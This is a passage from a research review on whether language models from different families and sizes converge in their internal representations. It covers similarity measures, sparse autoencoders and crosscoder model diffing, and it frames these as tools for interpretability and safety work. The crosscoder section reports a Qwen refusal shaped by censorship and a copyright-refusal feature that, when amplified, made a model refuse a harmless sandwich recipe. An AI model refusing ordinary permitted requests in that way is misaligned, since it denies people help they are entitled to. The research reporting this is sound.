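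Other changes of meaning, such as changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", had almost no effect on agreement. The models may still represent who advised whom, but the difference contributes little to the distances between sentences. A high similarity score is therefore almost no evidence of whether two models represent such roles in the same way. Some of the agreement may have little to do with meaning, since it was still 0.31 when both models were given lists of made-up words.

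Wu and Khosla found stronger agreement in the overall arrangement than in small neighbourhoods, whereas Gröger and colleagues found convergence in neighbourhoods but little in the overall arrangement. Both results can hold because Wu and Khosla's is about the level of agreement, while Gröger and colleagues' is about how agreement changes with capability. For example, two weak models might agree at 0.55 overall and 0.05 locally, and two strong models at 0.55 and 0.15. Overall agreement is higher in both pairs, but only local agreement rises with capability. The studies also measured different things. Wu and Khosla tested whether two language models rank the distances among nearby sentences in the same order, while Gröger and colleagues tested whether a language model and a vision model pick the same neighbours.

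Local agreement between language models also depends heavily on the inputs and on how researchers define "local". Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families long descriptions of photographs, compared the distances within each category of object, and found agreement between 0.94 and 0.98. They used every pair of descriptions in a category, whereas Wu and Khosla kept only the nearest sentences, whose distances are nearly equal and so hard to rank. Detailed descriptions may also give the models more to agree on than ordinary web sentences do. Neither study's number is the true level of fine-grained agreement, and agreement on a distinction that matters for safety could be as high as Koepke and colleagues found or as low as Wu and Khosla found.

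### Evidence that capability matters

The most direct evidence of convergence between language models comes from *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, July 2026), which compared 23 base models from six families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers put about 300 words into the same short prompts, which asked the model to think of, for example, a word's category, its typical situation or the feelings it evokes. At matching relative depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 on a form of CKA that removes the inflation caused by width. Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers shuffled the words among the prompts, so it depends on context as well as on the words themselves.

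The study's main interest is in how context moves a concept. If r(w, c) is the vector for word w in context c, and c₀ is a neutral prompt, the movement is:

φ(w, c) = r(w, c) − r(w, c₀)

A prompt about feelings might move a model's representations of "snake" and "spider" in similar directions and "table" in a different one. Hu and colleagues computed these movements for about 1,000 words and measured how closely other models matched Qwen2.5-32B in which words move alike. They chose Qwen2.5-32B because it scored highest of the models in the set on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A model's similarity to Qwen2.5-32B had a correlation of 0.779 with its MMLU score and 0.314 with its size, though the correlation with size was not statistically significant. On a second measure, which compares the main directions of movement, the correlations were 0.808 with MMLU score and 0.665 with size.

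This suggests that capability matters more than the number of parameters, but the sample is small and includes related models. The correlations use 16 models and exclude the Pythia models, which have no MMLU scores in the study. Five of the 16 are smaller Qwen2.5 models, and three others were made by pruning and distilling a larger Mistral model. Hu and colleagues also note that more capable models may simply have better training data. Similarity to one strong model is also weaker evidence of convergence than similarity among many strong models from different developers. Repeating the comparison with a reference model from another family would help test whether the result depends on the choice of reference.

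### Outputs agree more than activations

Picozzi compared activations with outputs in ten models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They include transformers and two other kinds of network, and they use four different tokenizers. Each model read the same set of contexts and produced a probability distribution over the next token for each one. The distance between two such distributions p and q is the Fisher–Rao distance:

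d(p, q) = 2 arccos Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

The distance between two contexts is 0 when the model makes identical predictions in both and reaches its maximum, π, when the predictions have no token in common. Picozzi calculated these distances within each model and then compared models by the rank order of the distances, as in RSA. This works even when the models have different vocabularies.

The average agreement was 0.88 for outputs and 0.62 for middle-layer activations. The activation figure is close to Wu and Khosla's 0.53, which also comes from ranking distances on natural text. The high agreement on outputs is not very surprising, because two models that predict the same language accurately must make similar predictions. Their output geometries therefore have to become more alike as the models improve, but their activations need not.

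Picozzi trained three kinds of network on pairs of artificial languages that had the same word frequencies but different rules for which word comes next. Changing the rules changed the output geometry almost exactly as expected, while changing the kind of network hardly affected it. This supports the idea that shared statistics in the training data cause much of the convergence, although it is direct evidence only for outputs.

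### Neighbours, wider structure or distances

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what models are supposed to be converging to. Two papers from September and October 2026 addressed this question using the same kind of image and caption data as Gröger and colleagues.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work mixed up two questions: whether agreement is local or global, and whether it concerns which inputs are related or how far apart they are. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two questions, the paper uses a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. With 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023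 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common.

Spanning-tree overlap rose with capability, just as neighbour overlap did, and across the 204 pairs the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are a link's rescaled lengths in the two models, and a smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. If a link is 10% longer in one model, its weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.39 at τ = 0.1. As expected, the scores fell as τ fell, but their rise with capability also flattened, both for neighbours and for spanning trees. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

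The global part of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so two models that share nearest neighbours also share much of their trees. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The other shared links, which carry information about wider structure, were usually more common than expected by chance, but there was no clear evidence that they increased with model size.

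In a set of 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and some of them may have little in common with it. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million and found that the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, a car photograph's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be another car in the same pose, while its nearest neighbour in the language model might be a car of the same make in any pose. Overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories rather than fine detail.

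Shi and colleagues argue that the fall comes at least partly from measuring overlap at ever shorter distances. That is true, but some pairs of language models still agree on fine detail. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of the same kind, such as OpenLLaMA 3B and 13B, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets. In a similar test by Shi and colleagues, with up to 16,384 captions, overlap between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed hardly fell. These pairs share a family or even a training recipe, so the results don't show how closely models from different developers would agree.

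### Whether the overall geometry converges is still open

Shi and colleagues also question the finding that calibration removes most of the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA differs between layers. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the threshold tends to reflect the chance level of the layer where it is highest, even if the best match is in another layer. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10, while a large one has 0.60 and 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.38, so the small model now scores higher. Calibration still reliably shows whether a pair of models beats chance, but it can distort comparisons between small and large models.

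The effect varied across four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with a set of vision models.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
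| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues used a fixed layer instead of the best one, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. Global convergence is therefore an open question again. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends rest on three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. The trends also depend on whether researchers clip extreme activation values before comparing models, as Huh and colleagues do. Without clipping, the trends at the middle layer of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The neighbour trend therefore holds under calibration but not under every reasonable choice of method.

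Convergence may not continue in stronger models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many more recent than those in the original study. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the line fitted to the older ones, and their agreement with a vision model levelled off. The trend partly continued on simpler language tests. The researchers held the vision model fixed, so it may be what limited agreement, and the result does not show that language models have stopped converging with each other.

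At most, this evidence supports the claim that separately trained open-weight language models arrange broad topics and common concepts in similar ways, well beyond chance, and that more capable models are probably more alike in how they represent the effect of context on a concept. It does not establish that models from different developers come to share fine distinctions as they improve. Applying either conclusion to frontier models is an extrapolation, because nearly all of these comparisons between language models use models with at most 32 billion parameters.

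## What distinguishes one model family from another

Models from different developers seem to arrange broad topics and common concepts in similar ways. The remaining differences could come from architecture, training data, post-training or lineage, since developers often make one model from another. Most comparisons use models that differ in all of these at once, but a few hold some fixed.

### Emotions in six families

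Jeong's April 2026 study compares families on the same set of concepts. It covers the base and instruct versions of six models: Gemma-3 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong counts the two Llama generations as separate families.

Jeong gave each model short third-person passages about 20 emotions, such as "afraid" and "proud", and some neutral passages. At every layer, Jeong averaged the last-token activations for each of these 21 categories and subtracted the average over all of them. For each model, Jeong then chose the layer where the 21 resulting vectors had the lowest average cosine similarity, to find where the emotions were most clearly separated, and compared the models at those layers with RSA.

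Excluding Gemma, correlations between the ten pairs of instruct models ranged from 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 0.92 for the two Llamas, with an average of 0.83. The base and instruct versions of the same model correlated at 0.92 to 0.99. Gemma's correlations were much lower, although those of its base version may reflect a measurement failure caused by its extreme anisotropy.

The table gives three more measurements at the chosen layer, with the base version first and the instruct version second. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the distances between emotions.

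| Model | Billions of parameters | Chosen layer (% of depth) | Anisotropy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 1 | 35 / 58 | 0.997 / 0.982 | 0.333 / 0.165 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 54 / 54 | 0.830 / 0.848 | 0.127 / 0.130 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 | 54 / 46 | 0.854 / 0.808 | 0.123 / 0.118 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 39 / 39 | 0.649 / 0.627 | 0.104 / 0.103 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7 | 41 / 41 | 0.532 / 0.491 | 0.097 / 0.093 |
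| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 38 / 38 | 0.642 / 0.680 | 0.096 / 0.106 |

Jeong concludes that families share one emotion geometry, that lineage visibly affects it, and that the chosen layer is characteristic of each family. Anisotropy and spread, however, fall as models grow. They correlate with parameter count at −0.82 and −0.89 respectively, and anisotropy correlates with width at −0.88.

### Family, size and chance in the emotion results

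The evidence on lineage comes from one pair of models, the two Llamas, and Meta made the smaller one by pruning the larger. The correlation of 0.92 therefore suggests only that a model derived from another keeps most of the original's emotion geometry.

The differences between the other families are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jeong writes that the correlations would be unusually high even for repeated runs of one model with different random seeds, but does not compare any such runs. The gap between 0.74 and 0.92 might therefore reflect differences between companies or ordinary variation between training runs. The high values may also reflect coarse agreement about which emotions are pleasant and which are unpleasant. About 90 of the 210 pairs of emotions combine one of each, so two models that agreed on little more than this split would already have a correlation well above zero.

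Jeong's claim that the chosen layer is a family trait depends on a single model. Part of the evidence is that the layer's correlation with model size is weak, at −0.48, and not statistically significant. Without the base version of Gemma, whose similarity scores Jeong treats as unreliable, the correlation among the other eleven models is −0.89, as strong as any correlation with size in the study. The chosen layer is around the middle of the network in the smaller models and at about 40% of the depth in the larger ones. Since only Llama appears at two sizes, these data can't separate the effect of family from that of size.

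Jeong's method of choosing the layer also has a problem. It scores each layer by the average cosine similarity between the 21 vectors, but Jeong subtracted the vectors' mean, so they add up to zero and the score is nearly fixed. Suppose there are only four emotions, with vectors of equal length. In one layer, "happy" and "blissful" point right while "sad" and "gloomy" point left. Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have −1, so the average is −1/3. In another layer, the four vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron, as far apart as they can be. Every pair has a cosine of −1/3, so the average is the same, although this layer separates the emotions much better. The score varies between layers only because the vectors have unequal lengths, so the chosen layer may not be the one that separates the emotions best.

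The trends with size have similar weaknesses. The base and instruct versions of a model are nearly duplicates, so the twelve models are closer to six independent data points. Llama is the only line with two sizes, and between 3 and 8 billion parameters, both anisotropy and spread fall slightly in its base versions but rise slightly in its instruct versions. The trends across all twelve models could be differences between developers that happen to line up with size.

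The meaning of spread is also unclear. Gemma's base version has the highest spread of all the models, and the largest models have some of the lowest. Yet Jeong describes low spread as a sign of an immature representation that barely distinguishes emotions, and names Gemma's base version as the example. A high spread could mean that a model distinguishes emotions sharply, or that it bunches them into a few opposing groups.

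Post-training changed Gemma's geometry considerably and the other models' very little. Jeong suggests that post-training mainly reshapes representations that are still disorganised, but presents this as a hypothesis because Gemma is the only such case.

### Comparisons with more models

Studying several sizes in each family makes it easier to separate the effects of family from those of size. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 models from ten families, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters, to find out which properties of a sentence determine where a model places it in its representation space.

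The models read about 7,700 artificial sentences that varied in 12 properties. One was the type of relative clause, as in "the boy that sees the girl" and "the boy that the girl sees". For each layer, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the distance between two sentences from their properties:

predicted distance = √(dᵀWd)

Here d lists the differences between the sentences. The entry for clause type, for example, is 0 if they have the same type and 1 if they don't. W contains a weight for each property and each pair of properties, chosen so that the predicted distances have the same order as the real ones. The researchers then shuffled one property at a time and recorded how much worse the predictions became. These importance scores make up the layer's "linguistic signature".

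Jalouzot and colleagues then tested which facts about two models best predict how similar their signatures are. Release date was the best predictor, followed by family. Parameter count, amount of training data and depth contributed less, and architecture type added little. Within a family, the formula also worked best at a similar relative depth whatever the model's size, but that depth differed between families. This is better evidence than Jeong's own data that families differ in where they organise information, although it concerns grammar rather than emotions.

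Release date is a proxy for many changes that happened together, including new kinds of attention and larger training sets, and models from one family often come out at about the same time. The signatures are only partial descriptions of the models. Predicted and real distances correlated at 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers, but at only about 0.2 near the beginning and end of the network. The researchers left out Pythia 2.8B because its signatures did not match those of its neighbours in size. They suspected a damaged file, which is reasonable, but the exclusion also makes the family look more uniform.

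Size also mattered little in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten Llama and Qwen models, including a DeepSeek distillation built on Qwen. The paper measures whether the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Four tokens can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of the distances within the two pairs. In a perfect tree, the two largest sums are equal. The score is half the difference between those two sums, divided by the largest distance in the sample.

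The published numbers can't come from this formula. With ordinary straight-line distances, the highest possible score is about 0.29, for the corners of a square, but the reported medians run from 0.31 to 0.996. It is therefore unclear what the scores reveal about trees, or even whether a high score means more or less tree-like. If the researchers made the same calculation for every model, the scores can still show which variables matter:

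- **Size:** Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters changed the final-layer score by −0.029 in the general Qwen 2.5 models and by +0.035 in the mathematical ones.
- **Model:** Among six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final-layer medians ranged from 0.429 to 0.633.
- **Layer:** In Qwen 2.5 7B, the score fell by 0.32 to 0.45 between the middle layers and the last one, depending on the type of prompt.

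Family accounts for only part of the difference between models of similar size. On programming prompts, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.676, the version specialised for code scored 0.438, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.522. The two Qwen models differed more from each other than the Qwen base model did from Llama. Yang and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not separate the effects of architecture, tokenizer, pretraining data and post-training.

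A trait can appear in one generation of a family and vanish in the next. *Spectral Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) studied attention patterns in 12 models from five families. It treated the tokens of a sentence as points in a network, with the attention between them as the strength of the links. Algebraic connectivity, a standard measure, is close to zero when such a network nearly splits into separate groups.

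The models processed matching active and passive sentences in ten languages. In layer 2 of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, connectivity was about 0.90 for active English sentences and 0.14 for passive ones. In the other nine languages, it was almost the same for both. Phi-3.5-mini had the same weakness in English, but Phi-1.5, Phi-2, Phi-4 and the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models did not.

Noël attributes the collapse to Microsoft shifting its training focus from code to chat. This is plausible but untested, because successive Phi generations also differ in size, tokenizer and architecture. Noël also used a single layer-2 measurement to sort nine models into three groups without error. However, one group combined Llama with Mistral, and the Phi group contained only the two models with the collapse, so the measurement distinguishes types of attention pattern rather than model families.

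### Changing the architecture while keeping the data

Mamba models allow a more direct test of architecture because they have no attention heads. They instead carry forward a fixed-size summary, called the state, and update it at each token.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba 130M with Pythia 160M, which have the same width, tokenizer and training text (the Pile). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models and recorded the features' activity on a million tokens. They then matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

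Two repeats of the search put the result in context. One used a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and the other used a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

| Where the researchers looked for matches to Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Pythia with a different seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

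Changing the seed lowered the average match by 0.05, and changing the architecture as well lowered it by only another 0.02. Jeong's study lacks this kind of baseline. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth in both models. Individual neurons, unlike features, showed almost no similarity between models.

Simple features generally matched more closely than complex ones. The closest matches were mostly features that are active on one particular token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. For complex features, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues point out that two features with the same theme can differ in how strongly they respond to each example, so a lower correlation does not always mean a different concept. Still, a feature for something like deception would probably be complex, so the average of 0.74 is a poor guide to how well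 it would match. Mamba may also have a small advantage in this test because it has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gives twice as many candidates for each match.

A comparison of Mamba and Pythia found one clear difference in mechanism. Mamba, unlike Pythia, often writes information about a token into its state one position later, when it processes the next token. Anyone looking for that information in Mamba's state would need to look one position further along.

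A later comparison reports even stronger agreement, but its main number is not informative. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti et al., 2026) describes 99.98% of the features in Mamba 130M as aligned with a feature in Pythia 70M. It scores each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. The best matches scored between 0.23 and 0.41, so even the closest pair was active together on fewer than half of the tokens that activated either feature. The researchers set the threshold for "aligned" at 0.35 after seeing this range, and they had no baseline for chance overlap. Two unrelated features that were each active on 55% of tokens would score 0.38 by chance.

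The results of Jalouzot and colleagues also suggest that architecture is not the main cause of family differences. They compared one layer of Pythia 6.9B with layers at a similar depth in the other families. The layer with the most similar signature was in Mamba 790M and the least similar was in Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3 is a transformer like Pythia and much closer to it in size. The Mamba model and Pythia were trained on the same corpus, which could explain the resemblance, but they are also closer in age than Pythia and Qwen3 are. Separating these two explanations would require models of the same age and architecture trained on different data, as in DataDecide.

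### Searching for features that only one model has

Similarity scores measure how much two models differ but not what the difference is about. A crosscoder is a tool for finding out. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use it on models with different architectures. Their method works as follows:

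1. Both models read the same text, and the researchers pair up activations from their middle layers. If "1989" is one token in the first model but "198" and "9" in the second, they pair the activation at "1989" with the one at "9".
2. The crosscoder converts each pair of activations into a single set of active features, about 200 out of 131,072.
3. It then uses these features to rebuild both activations. For this step, every feature has one direction in model A and another in model B.

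If a feature helps to rebuild only model A's activations, its direction in model B should have a length close to zero. Researchers can therefore measure how exclusive a feature is to model A by comparing the lengths of its two directions:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

An R of 0.5 means that the feature matters equally to both models, and an R of 1 means that it belongs to model A alone. An ordinary crosscoder rarely produces an R of 1, because it is trained to reconstruct both models with few active features, which favors shared features. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of only 0.89.

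Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the features for each model and left the other 90% shared. A reserved feature can't help rebuild the other model's activations, so its R is exactly 0 or 1.

One of the features reserved for Qwen corresponded to agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Without intervention, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature's direction to Qwen's activations produced propaganda-like text, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. One of Llama's features corresponded to American exceptionalism and turned a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority. In tests on 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

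A second comparison paired GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. One feature in the OpenAI model controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Adding enough of this feature made the model cite copyright when refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers had not known about this difference in advance, which is encouraging for a method meant to find unexpected behaviour. They found another Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model. This is weak evidence that the finding holds across Chinese developers, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

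### How a "unique" feature can be an artefact

The crosscoder reserves 5% of its features, about 6,550, for Qwen alone and the same number for Llama alone. It would do this even if the two models were identical. If both models represent irony, the crosscoder could store it once as a shared feature, or twice, once in each model's reserved features. In the second case, irony would appear to be unique to each model.

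Jiralerspong and Bricken measured such errors with artificial data for which they knew the right answer. The data contained 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. Reserving features helped the crosscoder find more of these 102 concepts, but it usually produced more false alarms too. Some false alarms were shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

In the real models, most of the reserved features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied between training runs. With 5% of features reserved, the Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs and the American exceptionalism feature in two. The political features were not a random sample of the differences between Llama and Qwen, because earlier work had led the researchers to expect them, and they had used a language model to flag features whose descriptions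 suggested harm, bias or censorship.

To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they fitted a separate linear map between the two models and used it to translate the feature's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. All the features described above got the highest score for exclusivity. This is useful evidence because the linear map is independent of the crosscoder, but a feature would also get a high score if the map translated it badly.

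A feature may pass this test even though both models represent the concept. Llama may well represent the Communist Party's positions through a combination of directions or in another layer. The researchers claim only that Qwen has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and they recommend using the method for screening, followed by other tests.

Developers can shape political answers, copyright refusals and claims about identity in post-training. These differences might come from that stage, but Jiralerspong and Bricken did not trace their origin, and all four models had been post-trained. Repeating the search on base versions, where available, would show whether any of these features were already there after pretraining.

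## What changes inside a model with size

Comparing models of different sizes within one family avoids many of the differences between developers, but width, depth, learning rate and the amount of training data per parameter still vary.

The claim that larger models "represent more" can mean that they have concepts smaller models lack, or that the same concepts are easier to read in larger models. If a probe works at 7 billion parameters and fails at 1 billion, the small model may lack the concept or may store it in a form the probe can't read. The distinction matters because most interpretability research uses small models, and researchers can't learn to detect a concept by studying a model that doesn't have it.

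### More concepts than dimensions

Width matters because models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A space with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. A model can represent many more concepts if their directions overlap slightly, but then each active concept adds some noise to the readings of the others.

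A simple calculation shows how the noise depends on width. Suppose a model gives every concept a random direction of length 1, and 100 concepts are active at equal strength besides the one being read. The dot product of two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, so the 100 other concepts together add noise of about:

noise ≈ √(100 / d)

Suppose a model represents concepts as random directions, and 100 other concepts are active, each at strength 1, when someone measures whether one concept is present. The reading is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, plus interference from the other concepts. This interference has a standard deviation of 0.44 at width 512, the width of the smallest Pythia model, and 0.16 at width 4,096. Someone who called the concept present whenever the reading exceeded 0.5 would be wrong about 13% of the time in the narrow model and less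 than 0.1% of the time in the wide one, even though both models represent the concept equally strongly. Real models should do better than this, because training can give overlapping directions to concepts that rarely occur together.

Superposition could also lead a small model to leave concepts out. If a concept is rare and hardly improves predictions, the noise from representing it may hurt predictions more than the concept helps them. Common, simple concepts should then appear in models of every size, and rare or complex ones only in wider models.

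*GeoLAN* (Pan and Woodard, 2026) offers more direct evidence that small models depend on superposition. Pan and Woodard fine-tuned Gemma-3 models of 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B with two penalties, one meant to spread token vectors evenly in all directions and the other to diversify attention. Compared with a control run, the vectors became less bunched in Llama 3 8B and more bunched in Gemma-3 1B, by about 1.3 standard deviations in each case. They conclude that the 1B model has to pack different concepts into shared directions, so a penalty against bunching has the opposite effect.

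However, the penalty on bunching was probably too weak to have any effect. The penalty is the squared difference between the variance of the vectors along a random direction and 1/d, the value for evenly spread vectors. At a width of about 1,000, this can't exceed roughly 0.000002 per layer, and the training procedure multiplies it by 0.001 before adding it to an ordinary loss that is typically above 2. The attention penalty is a likelier cause of the changes, and so is the difference in weight decay, which only the control run used.

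### The same concepts at different sizes

The most direct search for shared concepts is *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025), which compared Gemma-2 2B with Gemma-2 9B. The researchers took existing sparse autoencoders for several layers of each model and paired features across the two models by their activity, as Wang and colleagues did for Mamba and Pythia. They then tested whether the paired features also had similar geometry. One of their measures, SVCCA, reduces each set of features to its main directions, finds the combinations that correlate best across the two sets, and averages those correlations.

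The highest SVCCA score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the small model and layer 19 of the large one, both near the middle. Early layers scored about 0.35, and comparisons with layer 39 of the large model averaged 0.37. Randomly paired features scored below 0.04. RSA scores followed the same pattern but were much lower, peaking at 0.22.

This is good evidence that many of the same concepts are present at both sizes, but the finding that middle layers agree most depends on the measure. The average correlation between the paired features' activity was instead highest near the end of the networks, at 0.70 for layers 22 and 39. Two features can be active on the same tokens without having the same geometric relations to other features. Google also trained both models by distillation from a larger model, so they are not independent.

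Son and colleagues also compared features for groups of related words. Words about nature and people scored 0.63, while words about countries and people scored 0.03, below the random baseline of 0.13. The researchers suggest that models are unlikely to group countries with people during training. But the first published score compares layer 10 with layer 10 and the second compares layer 10 with layer 19, so the choice of layers may explain the difference.

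The comparison can't show whether the 9B model has concepts that the 2B model lacks. Researchers choose the number of features in a sparse autoencoder before training it, so the count doesn't measure how many concepts a model has. A feature without a good match may represent a new concept, or the other autoencoder may have divided the same concept differently.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, looked for concepts that do not depend on language, mainly in Gemma-3 27B. Karne ran the model on 300 English sentences and their Russian paraphrases. For each pair, Karne divided the number of features active on both texts by the number active on at least one. The average was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If 15 features were active on each text, matching sentences would share about eight of them and unrelated sentences three or four.

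Karne repeated the core analyses on the 1B and 12B models and found the same pattern, so features that track meaning across languages seem to exist throughout this range of sizes. Because Karne compared texts within each model rather than features between models, the three models may not share the same features.

Even the 27B model could represent a concept without having a single feature that tracked it everywhere. Features automatically labelled with a topic missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. A feature labelled "deception" might have the same weakness, and no one could tell from the label.

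*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines moral concepts in open models from the research institute Ai2, including OLMo-2 1B and 7B. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, sorts moral concerns into six kinds, such as care versus harm and loyalty versus betrayal. For each kind, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell moral sentences from similar neutral ones, then compared the six probe directions.

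In the 1B model, the six moral directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson describes the geometry as stable from 1B to 7B, with five effective dimensions. That number rules out a single general "moral" direction but shows little else, because the calculation subtracts the average of the six directions, which leaves at most five dimensions, and six random directions would also give five.

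Reblitz-Richardson also added random noise to the activations until the probes failed. Many of the 7B model's probes still worked at a noise level of 10, so Reblitz-Richardson raised the maximum to 100. Noise of a fixed size does less damage to larger activations, so without an adjustment for activation size, this greater tolerance is not evidence that the 7B model represents moral concepts more clearly. In a comparison of two OLMo architectures, that adjustment accounted for the difference in robustness. The probes also had only 64 training sentences per concept, and the size comparison covers only two models.

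### A width threshold that has not been confirmed

Models of different sizes may arrange the same concepts differently. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) reported that the arrangement changes at a particular width. The paper measured whether the distances between activations line up more closely with the directions that the unembedding matrix uses to score the next token than with random sets of directions. It covered seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families.

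Alignment in the intermediate layers was well above random at every size. The late layers kept it in models with a width of 2,048 or more, but gradually lost it during training in models with a width of 1,024 or less, even while predictions kept improving. In Pythia, the dividing line falls between 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The small models still had the underlying structure, but a few dominant directions had moved away from the ones that the unembedding matrix uses. Removing those dominant directions restored the alignment. If the result is right, predictive structure is present in narrow models but easier to read in wide ones.

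The loss of alignment could come from training small models for too long, rather than from their width. The 410-million-parameter model trained on about 730 tokens per parameter, and the 1-billion-parameter model on about 300. Depth is a less likely explanation, because the 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the smaller one.

In November 2026, Xu replaced the paper with a rewrite, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. Its main text no longer includes the threshold and gives no reason for the removal. Until someone reproduces the threshold, it should not guide the choice of models for safety research.

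In the new version of the paper, Xu tested models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters by changing the final activation along the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. At every size, these changes moved the logits less on average than random changes of the same length, but changed the prediction several times as much.

Suppose a model completes "She poured the milk into the" with "cup" or "glass", each with 50% probability. Raising one logit by a small amount ε and lowering the other by ε moves the logits by a squared distance of 2ε² and changes the prediction by a KL divergence of about ε²/2. The same change to two very unlikely words moves the logits just as far but leaves the prediction almost unchanged. Much of the difference between the most likely words lies in the directions that the unembedding amplifies least. Distance-based measures such as CKA could therefore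 rate two models as nearly identical even though they would choose different words. Xu did not test this on the measures themselves.

Some changes in geometry seem to be common to many sizes. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked how many directions the activations spread over during pretraining. OLMo models from 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion all went through the same three phases. Two models at different points in this sequence could therefore differ in geometry even if size had no effect on where they end up.

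Training settings can also produce an apparent size trend. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that batch size and weight decay strongly affect effective rank, a measure of how many directions a matrix or set of vectors really uses. Neither effective rank nor the study's other geometric measures reliably predicted performance. Developers often change training settings along with size, so a trend such as Jeong's fall in anisotropy may reflect those settings rather than size. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) makes the stronger claim that scale causes qualitative reorganisations in how models represent reasoning. Supporting such a claim would require showing that the change persists when training settings are held fixed.

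### Truth and deception

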